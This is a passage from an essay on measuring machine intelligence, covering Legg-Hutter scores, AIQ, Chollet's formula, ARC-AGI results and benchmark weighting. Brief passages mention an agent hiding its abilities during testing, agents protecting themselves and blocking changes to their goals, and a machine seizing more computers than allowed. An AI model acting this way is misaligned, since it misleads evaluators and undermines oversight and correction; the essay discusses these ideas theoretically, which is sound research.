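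Widening a test to include ethics wouldn't resolve this dispute. An ethics exam tests whether an agent gives the right answers, and a skilled con artist who understands other people's values well might pass it easily. A machine could therefore score very well in virtually all domains of interest, and we still wouldn't know whether it cares about any of them. Müller and Cannon raise a real question about what a machine would do after reflecting on its goals, but it concerns how particular machines behave, which no definition of intelligence can settle. Arbital makes a related point about definitions that require reasonable goals. Refusing to call a machine intelligent doesn't make it less powerful if it can build structures that capture the energy of a whole star.

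### A paperclip maker in a staple test

Suppose an agent has two levers, one that makes a paperclip and one that makes a staple. In each test, the tester wants one of the two products, and the agent gains a point for each item of that kind and loses a point for each of the other. The agent can learn which product the tester wants in a few unscored practice rounds. Half the tests are for paperclips and half for staples.

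| Agent | Paperclips wanted | Staples wanted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert that seeks payment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Novice that seeks payment and is right 60% of the time | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Expert that seeks charges | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Expert devoted to paperclips | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Agent that picks levers at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expert devoted to paperclips ranks below the novice and ties with an agent that picks levers at random. Adding more products would not help, because the expert would make paperclips whatever the tester wanted. Such an average is equivalent to performance in one elaborate environment with a fixed goal, so an agent with a different goal can do badly however capable it is.

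A high score is therefore better evidence of what an agent can do than a low score is. Barring luck, an agent that scores high can do the task, but one that scores low may be unable to do it, may want something else or may not have tried very hard. For example, a bored child can fail a puzzle that they would solve for a bar of chocolate.

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) looked for this gap in models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. They measured how well each model did on the separate parts of a task, then estimated how well it would do on the whole task if it fully applied its abilities. Most models fell short of this estimate on some tasks, especially when they had to gather information. For example, most could estimate a block's height from noisy measurements reasonably well on its own, but did much worse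 when it was one step in a larger task. Part of the shortfall may reflect a lack of ability rather than motivation, since combining steps could be a separate ability that tests of single steps would miss.

### Testing the agent with a different goal

One possible fix is to ask what the agent could do if it had the tester's goal. Testers often give people that goal by paying them. A tester could similarly offer the paperclip expert a thousand paperclips for every staple it makes, much as the threatening machine in Häggström's example offers a heap of them. The expert would then make staples, and its average would rise from 0 to 1.

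A tester can try to get an agent to show its abilities by offering it something it wants, such as paperclips. This works only if the tester knows what the agent wants and can provide it, and some agents want nothing a tester can provide. The agent also has to believe the offer and not expect to get more paperclips by hiding its abilities.

The alternative is to change the agent's goal directly. This is easy with a satellite navigation system, but Deep Blue has no separate component in which an engineer could replace "win at chess" with "make staples". The engineer would have to rebuild much of the machine, and the test would then measure the engineer's work. Unlimited changes could make any machine good at anything, so somebody has to decide which changes leave it the same agent. This approach fits the orthogonality thesis best because it scores everything except the goal, but it works only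 if the goal is a distinct part of the agent.

### Taking the absolute value

Alexander and Hutter consider a different fix. They extend Legg and Hutter's framework to include punishments, so that rewards run from −1 to 1. They define an agent's dual as one that treats every reward as a punishment and every punishment as a reward. The dual uses all the original agent's skill to be punished as much as possible. In the table, the expert that seeks charges is the dual of the one that seeks payment.

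An environment $\mu$ also has a dual, $\bar\mu$, in which every reward has the opposite sign. When the dual agent $\bar\pi$ acts in the dual environment, the two reversals cancel out, so it behaves exactly as $\pi$ does in $\mu$. But each payment has the opposite sign, so its total is the negative of the original:

$$V_{\bar\mu}^{\bar\pi}=-V_\mu^\pi.$$

Now suppose the reference machine is symmetric, as Alexander and Hutter propose. They make it so by starting each program with one of two keywords, one of which reverses the rewards. An environment and its dual then have equal weight, and adding up over all environments gives

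$$\Upsilon(\bar\pi)=-\Upsilon(\pi).$$

So on a symmetric machine, reversing the way an agent reads rewards reverses the sign of its score. An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so its score equals its own negative and must be 0. For example, if it always presses the same button and earns 0.3 in one environment, it loses 0.3 in the dual environment. The agent that does nothing therefore scores 0 on any symmetric machine, whereas Leike and Hutter could construct a machine that put it near the top.

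Under this measure, an agent that skilfully seeks punishment has a very negative score. Alexander and Hutter suggest that one could instead suppose that the agent wants to be punished and score it by the absolute value $|\Upsilon(\pi)|$, which they say is closer to Bostrom's thesis. They compare the agent to someone who answers every question wrong on a true-false test. On a test with 100 questions, a guesser would get them all wrong less than once in $10^{30}$ attempts, so the person almost certainly knows the answers. Alexander and Hutter treat the two measures as equally valid. The ordinary score measures performance, and the absolute value measures how consistently an agent can push rewards to either extreme.

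The comparison works because getting every question wrong on a true-false test is as hard as getting every question right. A guesser gets all of ten true-false questions wrong about 0.1% of the time, but with four options per question this rises to about 6%. Other tests, such as opening a safe, take no skill to fail. A very low score on most practical tests is therefore little evidence of hidden skill.

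More seriously, the absolute value doesn't help the paperclip expert. It raises the score of the expert that seeks charges from −1 to 1, but the paperclip expert ignores payments, so it scores 0 either way. An agent can also score 0 while responding to rewards. Alexander and colleagues prove that if an agent randomly picks one of several others to imitate for a whole test, its score is the average of theirs, weighted by the probability of picking each. An agent that tosses a coin at the start to decide whether to seek payments or charges therefore scores 0, although it pursues whichever it picks with perfect skill.

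### Scoring an agent by its own goal

The paperclip expert does perfectly by its own standards, so perhaps its intelligence should be judged by those standards. In *What is Intelligence?*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Luke Muehlhauser starts from Legg and Hutter's informal definition and interprets it as "optimization power", an agent's power to shape the world according to its own preferences. He then divides this by the resources the agent uses, to get what Yudkowsky called efficient cross-domain optimisation. If two agents get equally good results, the one that uses fewer resources is more intelligent. Legg and Hutter chose not to count efficiency.

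MIRI calls this a working definition and admits it is imprecise. A note suggests making it more precise by measuring optimisation power over a standard distribution of preferences and environments, with more weight on those that matter to us. For instance, an AI's ability to do science would count for more than its ability to paint abstract art. But the measure would then be an average over goals again, and someone would have to choose the weights.

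Measuring an agent only by its own goal avoids that problem but creates another, because almost any behaviour is perfect by some standard. A stone, for example, would score perfectly on the goal of staying where it is. In the table, a broken machine with its lever stuck on paperclips would get the same scores as the paperclip expert.

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a measure that deals with this by charging for complicated explanations. It looks for a goal $U$ and a set of beliefs $\zeta$ that make sense of what an agent does. The agent has an intelligence of at least $g$ if, for some choice of $U$ and $\zeta$, every policy $\pi'$ that would do at least as well by that goal and those beliefs satisfies

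$$C(\pi')\ \ge\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\zeta_0\,\Vert\,\zeta)+C(U)+g.$$

Here $C$ measures complexity, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\zeta_0\Vert\zeta)$ measures how far the beliefs are from a standard starting point, $\zeta_0$. By this measure, an agent is intelligent if its goal is simple to state but hard to achieve as well as the agent does.

Suppose that "make paperclips" has a complexity of 200, that the agent's beliefs add 100, and that any policy that makes as many paperclips has a complexity of at least 5,000. The agent's intelligence is then at least 4,700. The stone scores almost zero, because a policy of doing nothing is at least as simple as any goal and beliefs that would explain it. Inventing a special goal such as "do exactly what this agent does" doesn't raise the score either, because the goal is about as complex as the behaviour itself. Expert agents devoted to paperclips, staples or punishment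 can all score highly.

But the score still depends on the goal. A highly intelligent machine whose only goal is to sit still would behave much like the stone, at least until something tried to move it, and would score about as low. Under this measure, the orthogonality thesis therefore needs another exception, for goals too easy to require intelligence. The score also depends on the choice of $\zeta_0$ and the complexity measure.

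Other researchers have tried to measure how far a system has a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) examines how far a system can be seen as optimising a goal, and describes earlier work by Orseau and colleagues that estimates the probability that a system is an agent rather than "just a device". In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) review attempts to find goals in a system's behaviour and in its internal workings, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If they are right, a score for how well a system achieves its own goal depends partly on what the observer decided that goal was. Similarly, whether a dart that lands in the 5 is a good throw depends on whether the player was aiming for the 5 or the 20.

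### Scoring success at generally useful things

Taylor's own suggestion, as a rough definition, is that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals. This avoids having to identify the agent's final goal. Convergent instrumental goals are intermediate goals that, Bostrom argues, agents with very different final goals will often pursue. For example, most goals that lie in the future are easier to achieve if the agent still exists then, so it has a reason to protect itself even if it doesn't value its own survival. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its final goal.

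A paperclip maker and a staple maker would both learn to harness energy, so this test would rank them by how well they did it. It would also give the orthogonality thesis some content, because we could measure intelligence first and then ask whether the other differences between equally intelligent agents look like goals. Taylor calls this reverse engineering, because it doesn't assume from the start that an agent has a final goal.

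The definition works badly for tasks that offer nothing to accumulate, such as answering a single mathematics question, which an agent can do without gathering energy or protecting itself. It also underrates capable agents with modest aims. Suppose two machines are equally able to acquire computers, but one takes only those its owners allow while the other takes all it can. The second achieves more of the convergent goals, so it counts as more intelligent. A tester could instead measure what each machine could acquire if it tried, but that brings back the problem of testing an agent on a goal it doesn't have.

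Deciding what counts as generally useful also involves averaging over goals. Energy qualifies because it helps with most final goals, but "most" depends on how we weight them, just as POWER depends on the distribution of rewards. The choice of weights probably matters less for energy than for staples, though, because energy may be useful for goals that have little else in common.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) tries to avoid goals by measuring the computing capacity that makes achieving them possible. It says that people judge intelligence partly by how many different, correct responses a system gives across different situations. But an agent may not share that standard of correctness. Someone who deliberately answers every question wrong would seem, by this measure, to have no intelligence.

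### Is intelligence helpful by definition?

Intelligence sometimes seems to be a handicap, but it can't be one overall if it is defined as success at achieving goals. Suppose a lender can inspect borrowers' programs and lends only to machines that are too simple to cheat. A clever machine would be refused a loan that a simple one would get. If a measure gave enough weight to lenders like this, the simple machine would be the more intelligent of the two by definition, and it would make no sense to say that the other machine did worse overall because it was more intelligent.

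A defender of the definition can reply that such lenders would carry little weight in any reasonable average. And if extra memory made an agent less successful across a wide range of ordinary environments, we might fairly conclude that it hadn't made the agent more intelligent. But then "intelligence helps agents to achieve their goals" is true by definition. To test it, researchers would need to measure intelligence by something other than success, such as how well an agent plans or forms abstractions. They could then check whether better planners usually get more of what they want, and whether they tend to want the same things.

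## Tests built from formal definitions

To find out whether better planners get more of what they want, researchers need a score they can calculate. The Legg-Hutter score can't be calculated because no program can compute its weights for every environment. Several researchers have therefore built tests that approximate it, fix what they see as its faults, or replace it with a different kind of average.

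### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the score into a prototype test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. Instead of looking for the shortest program for each environment, they generate programs at random, bit by bit, and use each one as an environment. A particular program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. Short programs therefore appear more often, and a plain average already includes the weights:

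$$\hat\Upsilon(\pi)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat V_{p_i}^{\pi}$$

Here $N$ is the number of programs, and $\hat V_{p_i}^{\pi}$ is the reward that agent $\pi$ collects in one trial with program $p_i$. Different programs can produce the same environment, and all of them add to its weight, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula counts only the shortest. Counting them all avoids the work of calculating complexity. An earlier test, the C-test, did calculate it, and needed more than two trillion program runs for one 15-symbol program.

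The reference machine runs BF, a programming language with eight commands. They move a pointer along a tape, change the symbol there, read input, write output and repeat other commands. Legg and Veness chose BF because random programs in it are easy to generate, and they added a ninth command that writes a random symbol. In each round, the test runs the program with the agent's recent actions as input. The first symbol the program writes becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the second becomes the observation. Some programs would run forever, so the test discards any that take more than 1,000 steps in a round. About 90% of programs stay within the limit.

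Suppose the tape has five symbols, 0 to 4, which stand for rewards of −100, −50, 0, 50 and 100. The program `,..` reads the agent's latest action and writes it twice, as the reward and as the observation. An agent that plays 4 gets 100 points a round, and one that plays 0 loses 100.

The first bit of every program determines whether the sign of the rewards is reversed. An agent that ignores its rewards therefore averages zero, while one that learns from them can get close to 100 in both versions of the example. Ten years later, Alexander and Hutter proposed symmetric machines on which one of the keywords reverses the sign in the same way.

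Legg and Veness compared six kinds of agent. Random ignores both observations and rewards. Freq tracks the average reward for each action but ignores observations. Q(0) and Q(λ) are forms of Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of the long-run reward each action tends to bring after each observation. HLQ(λ) also adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI is a cut-down version of AIXI that learns a model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

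In trials of 100,000 rounds, the agents finished in the order listed here, from Random at zero to MC-AIXI at the top. Legg and Hutter had only argued informally that agents with more memory and foresight score higher overall, so this was the first measured support for their ranking. But in shorter trials every learner scored lower, and MC-AIXI lost the top place because its complex model takes longer to learn.

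The order of the agents stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols to 2, 10 or 20, or swapped the positions of the reward and the observation. They were also encouraged that BF was the first and only reference machine they tried. But the stable order is weak evidence against the worry about reference machines, because a slightly modified BF needs only a short translation to and from the original. Comparing BF with a language that has built-in geometry or arithmetic would be a harder test.

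### What the test costs

Legg and Veness used 10,000 sampled programs per test for every agent except MC-AIXI, which was much slower to run. Each program ran for 100,000 rounds, so a test took about a billion rounds. Halving the sampling error would take four times as many programs.

They used several methods to reduce the time the test took. Running it on many processor cores made it about ten times as fast. Concentrating on the kinds of program where results varied most cut the time by another factor of about four. For example, programs of ten symbols or fewer made up almost 40% of the environments but only 20% of the sample, and the final average corrected for the difference. They could also compare two agents on the same programs, so that neither got an easier set.

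Weighting the sampler toward longer programs made sense. Legg and Veness found that environments with fewer than five symbols weren't very interesting, though many with 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible to them.

*Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (Vadinský, 2018) repeated the experiments. Freq and the three Q-learning agents scored much as before, but MC-AIXI's scores differed. Contrary to the original report, changing the number of available actions also affected the results somewhat. Vadinský considered the test reliable overall but sensitive to its settings, and suggested that the small differences between agents might mean the environments were too simple. A separate review, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (Vadinský, 2018), still judged AIQ the best practical candidate at the time.

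A later experiment strengthens the suspicion that the environments are too simple. *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) tested two methods that train neural networks to choose actions. With enough training, the methods' best scores were comparable to those of Q-learning, which dates from 1989. The differences were large only when training was short. Neural networks can handle far more complicated situations than a small table can, but a test made of tiny programs barely measures this advantage.

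### An anytime test

A billion rounds is too many for any person or animal to complete. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, had already set out to design a test suitable for people, animals, machines and extraterrestrials, at any level of ability and any speed. They called it an anytime test because an examiner can stop it at any point and still have an estimate, though a longer test gives a better one.

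A short test can use only a few environments, so Hernández-Orallo and Dowe require each one to discriminate between agents. An environment where every agent gets full marks doesn't change the ranking in Legg and Hutter's infinite sum, but if 15 of the 20 environments in a practical test are like that, the examiner has wasted three quarters of the session.

The environments must also react immediately. Legg and Hutter include environments in which a choice is rewarded only after a million rounds, but a test that lasts a hundred rounds can't detect whether the agent chose well in them. Excluding these environments makes the test practical, but it also means the test measures less long-term planning.

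A third requirement is balance, meaning that random agents should have an expected score of zero. Suppose random agents average 0.9 a round in one environment and 0.1 in another. An average of 0.8 would then be poor in the first and excellent in the second, so adding the two scores together would make little sense. Legg and Veness credit Hernández-Orallo and Dowe with the idea.

The test needs a measure of complexity that a computer can calculate, which rules out Kolmogorov complexity. One alternative, devised by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A short program that needs $2^{60}$ steps then counts as 60 bits longer. Under this measure, factorising enormous numbers would also no longer count as easy.

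Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter's measure does, and they adapt the test to the subject. Many computerised exams adapt similarly, giving harder questions after a run of correct answers and easier ones after mistakes. One purpose of adapting the test is to avoid choosing between simple and complex environments in advance, so that capable subjects don't spend a long time on trivial tasks and less capable ones don't spend it on tasks far beyond them.

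Two subjects may then face entirely different environments, so their scores are comparable only if the complexity scale is reliable. If the scale overrates an environment's difficulty, anyone who happens to reach it gets too much credit. The designer no longer sets a fixed weight for each task, but still has to decide how much success at one level is worth relative to another.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe offer timed and untimed versions of their test. The timed version takes account of the subject's speed, which Legg and Hutter's measure ignores. Balanced environments help because a subject who presses buttons quickly but at random still earns nothing on average. But if the score is the average reward per round so far, a subject could get a lucky reward at the start and then stop playing until time runs out. The scoring rule has to prevent that without penalising subjects who stop to think.

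### People against a table

The ANYNT project tried to put this approach into practice. *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) says the project aimed to produce formal tests that researchers could feasibly apply to a wide range of subjects. In an earlier study, *Comparing Humans and AI Agents* (2011), project members gave people and a simple Q-learning program the same kind of generated task.

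According to Legg and Veness, the tasks took place in small worlds with 3, 6 or 9 states. Random rules determined where each action led, and the rewarding and punishing states changed along a fixed random path. The researchers estimated the complexity of each world by compressing its description with gzip, a common file-compression program. People did no better than the Q-learning program.

The program, a table of numbers, scored about as well as a person but could not hold a conversation or find its way around an unfamiliar building. The test probably left out most of what people are good at, so its score probably doesn't measure intelligence in the everyday sense.

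Legg and Veness suspect that the worlds' simple random structure suited algorithms better than people. People rely on expectations about objects, space and cause and effect, which are useless or misleading in a world with random connections. The worlds are also small. Nine states and, say, four actions make only 36 combinations, which a program can store exactly but a person has to remember.

The tie shows that the sample of environments was enough to hide an enormous difference between two subjects, but it doesn't refute the idea of averaging over environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had also proposed classes of environment that contain other agents, as many games do, and these would test more of people's abilities. But choosing environments because people do well in them would make the test less universal.

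In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues keep human tasks out of their test for advanced AI models and base it on compression and prediction. They argue that measures independent of human questions and answers are a firmer basis for claims about AGI. The AI researcher François Chollet took the opposite approach.

### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that skill alone is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can "buy" it. They can write the solution into a program or train it on enormous amounts of data. Chollet defines intelligence instead as how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into new skills, over a stated range of tasks. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

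$$I=\operatorname*{Avg}_{T\in\text{scope}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_C p_C\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T+E_{T,C}}\right].$$

The terms have the following meanings:

- $T$ is a task, and the scope is the set of tasks the tester cares about.
- $\theta_T$ is the level of skill the system must reach on the task, and $\omega_T$ is the weight, which expresses how much the tester values that skill.
- $C$ is a curriculum, meaning a course of practice that gets the system to the required level, and $p_C$ is its probability.
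- $P_T$ stands for priors. It is the share of the information in the task's solution that the system has before practice begins.
- $E_{T,C}$ stands for experience. It is the amount of relevant new information the system receives during practice, divided by the length of the solution. Information that the system fails to retain counts again the next time it appears.
- $GD_{T,C}$ is the generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that the system couldn't get simply by combining its priors with the best solution to the practice material.

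Suppose that the shortest adequate solution to a task takes 1,000 bits and that three systems all reach the required skill. The first two start with 200 bits of the solution. One absorbs the other 800 the first time it meets them, but the other has to see them six times. A programmer has given the third system 950 bits in advance. If we set the weight and the skill level to 1 and give each system a single curriculum, the formula produces these scores:

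| System | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 0.10 |
| Pre-programmed system | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

All three would get the same mark on an ordinary test of skill, but the formula ranks them in a sensible order. Legg and Hutter's score would do so only through the rewards that the slow learner missed while learning.

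Chollet's measure is still an average over tasks, so the weights can reverse a ranking here too. If the slow learner beats the fast one by 0.4 to 0.1 on a second task, the fast learner still leads overall by 0.30 to 0.25 with equal weights. Doubling the second task's weight puts the slow learner ahead by 0.45 to 0.35. Chollet accepts this and treats the weight as a subjective value.

### Why Chollet limits the scope

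Chollet rejects a universal scope partly because of the no-free-lunch theorem. Every known intelligent system, including the human mind, relies on structure that only some problems have. For example, people are good at finding a nearly shortest route through a set of points but bad at finding the longest one, even though the two problems are formally similar. Chollet concludes that human intelligence is general only within the range of tasks people have had reason to deal with.

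The theorem alone doesn't rule out a universal scope, since Legg and Hutter's weights break the tie. Chollet's practical argument against that scope is better. We can interpret a comparison between two systems only if the tasks make sense for both and we know roughly what prior knowledge each had. Human intelligence is the only general intelligence we know well, so Chollet thinks a test should openly use human-like tasks and priors. The similar scores of people and Q-learning support this, because they came from a test that was designed not to favour humans and left out most human abilities.

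Because its scope is limited, the score can't measure how well a system would do at useful tasks that no person can attempt, and it would understate the intelligence of a machine with very different strengths.

Nobody can calculate the formula, because its terms depend on the lengths of the shortest programs. Chollet therefore published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, meant to hold those terms roughly constant. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules need only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. The test puzzles are secret, so developers can't supply the solutions, and each puzzle has too few examples to allow much practice. If solvers start with similar priors and get the same experience, the share of puzzles each one solves should indicate how efficiently it learns.

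### The results at the end of 2026

By December 2026, AI systems could solve most of the puzzles in the second version, ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won that year's competition with 91.25% on the secret puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous winner, and that three other teams also passed 85%.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games, rose even faster. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score for a leading model rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% in the standard set-up by early December. The scoring rule exaggerates this growth because it squares the ratio of human to agent actions, but the models clearly became much better at learning unfamiliar games.

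They also became efficient in at least one way that Chollet's definition requires. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model worked out the rules of each game and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. This is evidence against the view that language models can only repeat familiar patterns.

However, the number of actions measures only the experience a model gains during the game. In Chollet's formula, everything the model learned beforehand counts as part of its priors, and a large language model has read far more than any person could. ARC-AGI limits the knowledge its puzzles require but doesn't measure how much a system already has. A high score therefore shows that a system can now acquire these skills quickly, but not how much preparation that took, which is half of what Chollet wanted to measure.

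Two entries on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard show how much this omission could matter. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 87.22 for a system built on a language model with 176 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Faisal reports a score of 35.69% for a model that had about 2,300 times fewer parameters (76 million) and had not been trained on other material beforehand. Parameters aren't the same as priors, but if the larger model also started with vastly more relevant knowledge, Chollet's formula could rank the smaller one higher.

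Human design also contributes to the scores. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, none decisive on its own. The system's instructions lead it to test hypotheses about a game in short bursts of actions and to save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files. The system was not trained on the test games, but a person's knowledge of how to investigate a new game still went into building it.

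The software around a model can matter more than a new version of the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes settings that let GPT-5.6 retain its reasoning and compress long histories. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the standard set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these settings. Zeng and colleagues had a model write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happened in the game. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing the model, though they reran games where it scored below 80, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result.

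Similar gaps affect comparisons between companies. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard set-up and 100% with software that carried its reasoning from one move to the next. Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points under the standard rules, but its standard score is lower than either rival's score with the extra software. Chollet's formula applies to a whole system, so it could assign a score to each combination of model and software, but it doesn't measure how intelligent "the model" is on its own.

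Another choice is whether efficiency should include the cost of computing power. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots performance against cost per task and treats the relationship as a key measure of efficiency, whereas Chollet's formula counts only information. In the standard set-up, ARC Prize spent about $48,000 testing GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort, for a score of 38.6%, and about $26,000 at the highest effort, for 62.7%. The highest effort cost less because the model needed fewer moves, so it was more efficient by both measures. But a system that spent heavily on simulation to save a few moves would do well on Chollet's measure and badly on cost.

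The scope also changes as AI improves. ARC Prize says the series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so its designers look for things that people can do and machines can't. Faisal reports that, with ARC-AGI-2 nearly solved, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can create new ideas. This is a sensible way to find remaining weaknesses, but scores from different versions don't belong on a single scale. A model can score 90% on one version and 10% on the next without becoming less intelligent, because the designers have replaced the tasks it had mastered with tasks they expect it to fail.

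## Benchmark scores as weighted averages

Most claims about which AI model is best rest on a suite, a set of benchmarks whose scores are combined into one. A suite is a goal-averaged measure with a short list of tasks. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) explicitly replaces Legg and Hutter's uncomputable sum with one over a finite list of tasks, each with a "difficulty weight", and then divides a system's power consumption by the total to get watts per unit of intelligence. The paper derives limits on this figure from thermodynamics, but two people who choose different weights can still disagree about which of two machines is more efficient.

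A model's overall rank on a leaderboard can also be a poor guide to its performance on a particular kind of work. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes an overall Intelligence Index and a separate index for coding agents. According to its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Google's Neon came third overall in November, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. As a coding agent, Neon scored 59 at $6.86 a task, while Fable 5.2 scored 58 at $15.47. On these figures, a firm that only wants code written has no reason to pay more for Fable 5.2. The near-tie in coding isn't due only to how the indexes weight tasks, though, because each model ran inside its own maker's coding software and Fable 5.2 ran at a lower effort setting than in the overall ranking.

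### Weights nobody chose

Many benchmark weights are accidental. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks et al., 2020) introduced a test of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and the usual score is the share of all questions a model gets right. Professional law has 1,534 questions and abstract algebra has 100, so law counts about 15 times as much. Presumably nobody thinks law is that much more important, and the difference probably arose because practice questions for law were easier to find.

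Artificial Analysis sets its weights on purpose. It gives a quarter of the Intelligence Index to each of four categories, and the task counts that Artificial Analysis publishes show how different the index would be if every task counted equally:

| Category | Tasks | Weight in the index | Weight if all tasks counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | 848 | 25% | 16% |
| Coding | 198 | 25% | 4% |
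| Science | 110 | 25% | 2% |
| General | 4,000 | 25% | 78% |

One physics problem in the science category carries as much weight as 50 of the questions in the largest general test.

Stated weights can still mislead, because a test's effect on a ranking depends on its weight multiplied by the spread of its scores. For the index's physics test, Artificial Analysis started with 70 questions and removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both would also have solved the other 30, they would have scored about 84% and 78% on the full set. Removing the easy questions therefore widened the gap from 6 points to 11, which affects the difference between their index scores as much as raising the test's weight by three quarters.

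Conversions between scales have a similar effect. The largest test of knowledge work compares pairs of answers to produce Elo ratings, as in chess. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from each rating and divides by 2,000 to get a score between 0 and 1. With a 15% weight, a lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index, but it would add 1.5 points if the ratings were divided by 1,000 instead.

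Changes to the tests reversed the ranking of two models within two months. At the start of September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra. The two models then tied at 53 after the company upgraded one test and added another. In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a fifth version of the index, with two new tests and three upgraded ones, and Astra finished ahead. The new version also dropped a set of realistic work tasks that had counted for 20% of the index in June, more than any other test (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

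The fifth version also widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weights model (one that anyone can download) from 3 points to 12. The published totals are consistent with two explanations. One is that the old scores overstated the ability of models that had practised on public test questions, whereas developers can't prepare for the private questions that now make up 60% of the index. The other is that the new tests are harder and spread all the models out more.

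### When the weights matter

A formula shows how much two sets of weights can disagree. Suppose we standardise the scores, so that every test has the same average and spread across models, and suppose every pair of tests correlates at $r$. One person combines the tests with weights $w$ and another with weights $v$, each adding up to 1. When the two totals are multiplied out, each test paired with itself contributes $w_iv_i$, and each pair of different tests contributes $r\,w_iv_j$. Together these come to $r+(1-r)\,w\cdot v$, where $w\cdot v=\sum_i w_iv_i$. The correlation between the totals is therefore

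$$\frac{r+(1-r)\,w\cdot v}{\sqrt{\big(r+(1-r)\,w\cdot w\big)\big(r+(1-r)\,v\cdot v\big)}}.$$

Suppose there are two tests, and the two weightings are $w = (0.8, 0.2)$ and $v = (0.2, 0.8)$. Then $w\cdot v$ is 0.32, and $w\cdot w$ and $v\cdot v$ are both 0.68. The table gives the result for this pair of weightings and for the nine tests in the Intelligence Index.

| Weightings compared | $r=0$ | $r=0.5$ | $r=0.8$ |
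|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| The index's weights and nine equal weights | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The index's weights and weights by number of tasks | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

It's usually not worth arguing over whether a test should count for 10% or 15% of a benchmark score, even if the tests have nothing in common. Very uneven weights do matter, and they often result from counting every question equally, which gives more weight to tests with more questions.

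Test scores can be highly correlated across all models but much less so among the leaders. Suppose each score is the sum of a general part with a variance of 4 and a part specific to the test with a variance of 1. Two tests then have a correlation of 4/5, or 0.8. The leading models differ much less in general ability, so among them the general variance might be only 0.4, while the test-specific variance stays at 1. The correlation then falls to 0.4/1.4, or 0.29, and the agreement between the first pair of weightings in the table falls to 0.67. The choice of weights therefore matters most when ranking the leading models, which are the ones people look at.

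In the October results, six different models led at least one of the nine tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 12 points behind the leader overall but came first on a test of work in a computer terminal.

Changing the weights can change the gaps between models' scores even when it barely affects their ranking. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a measure of model quality and used it to estimate how fast the price of AI was falling at constant quality. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models, which correlated with the original at 0.998. But it changed the gaps between models enough to shift the estimated rate of price change by 0.49 log points a year, when the original estimate was a fall of 0.73. The choice of benchmarks therefore mattered a great deal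 for uses that depend on the size of the scores as well as the ranking.

### Is there a general factor?

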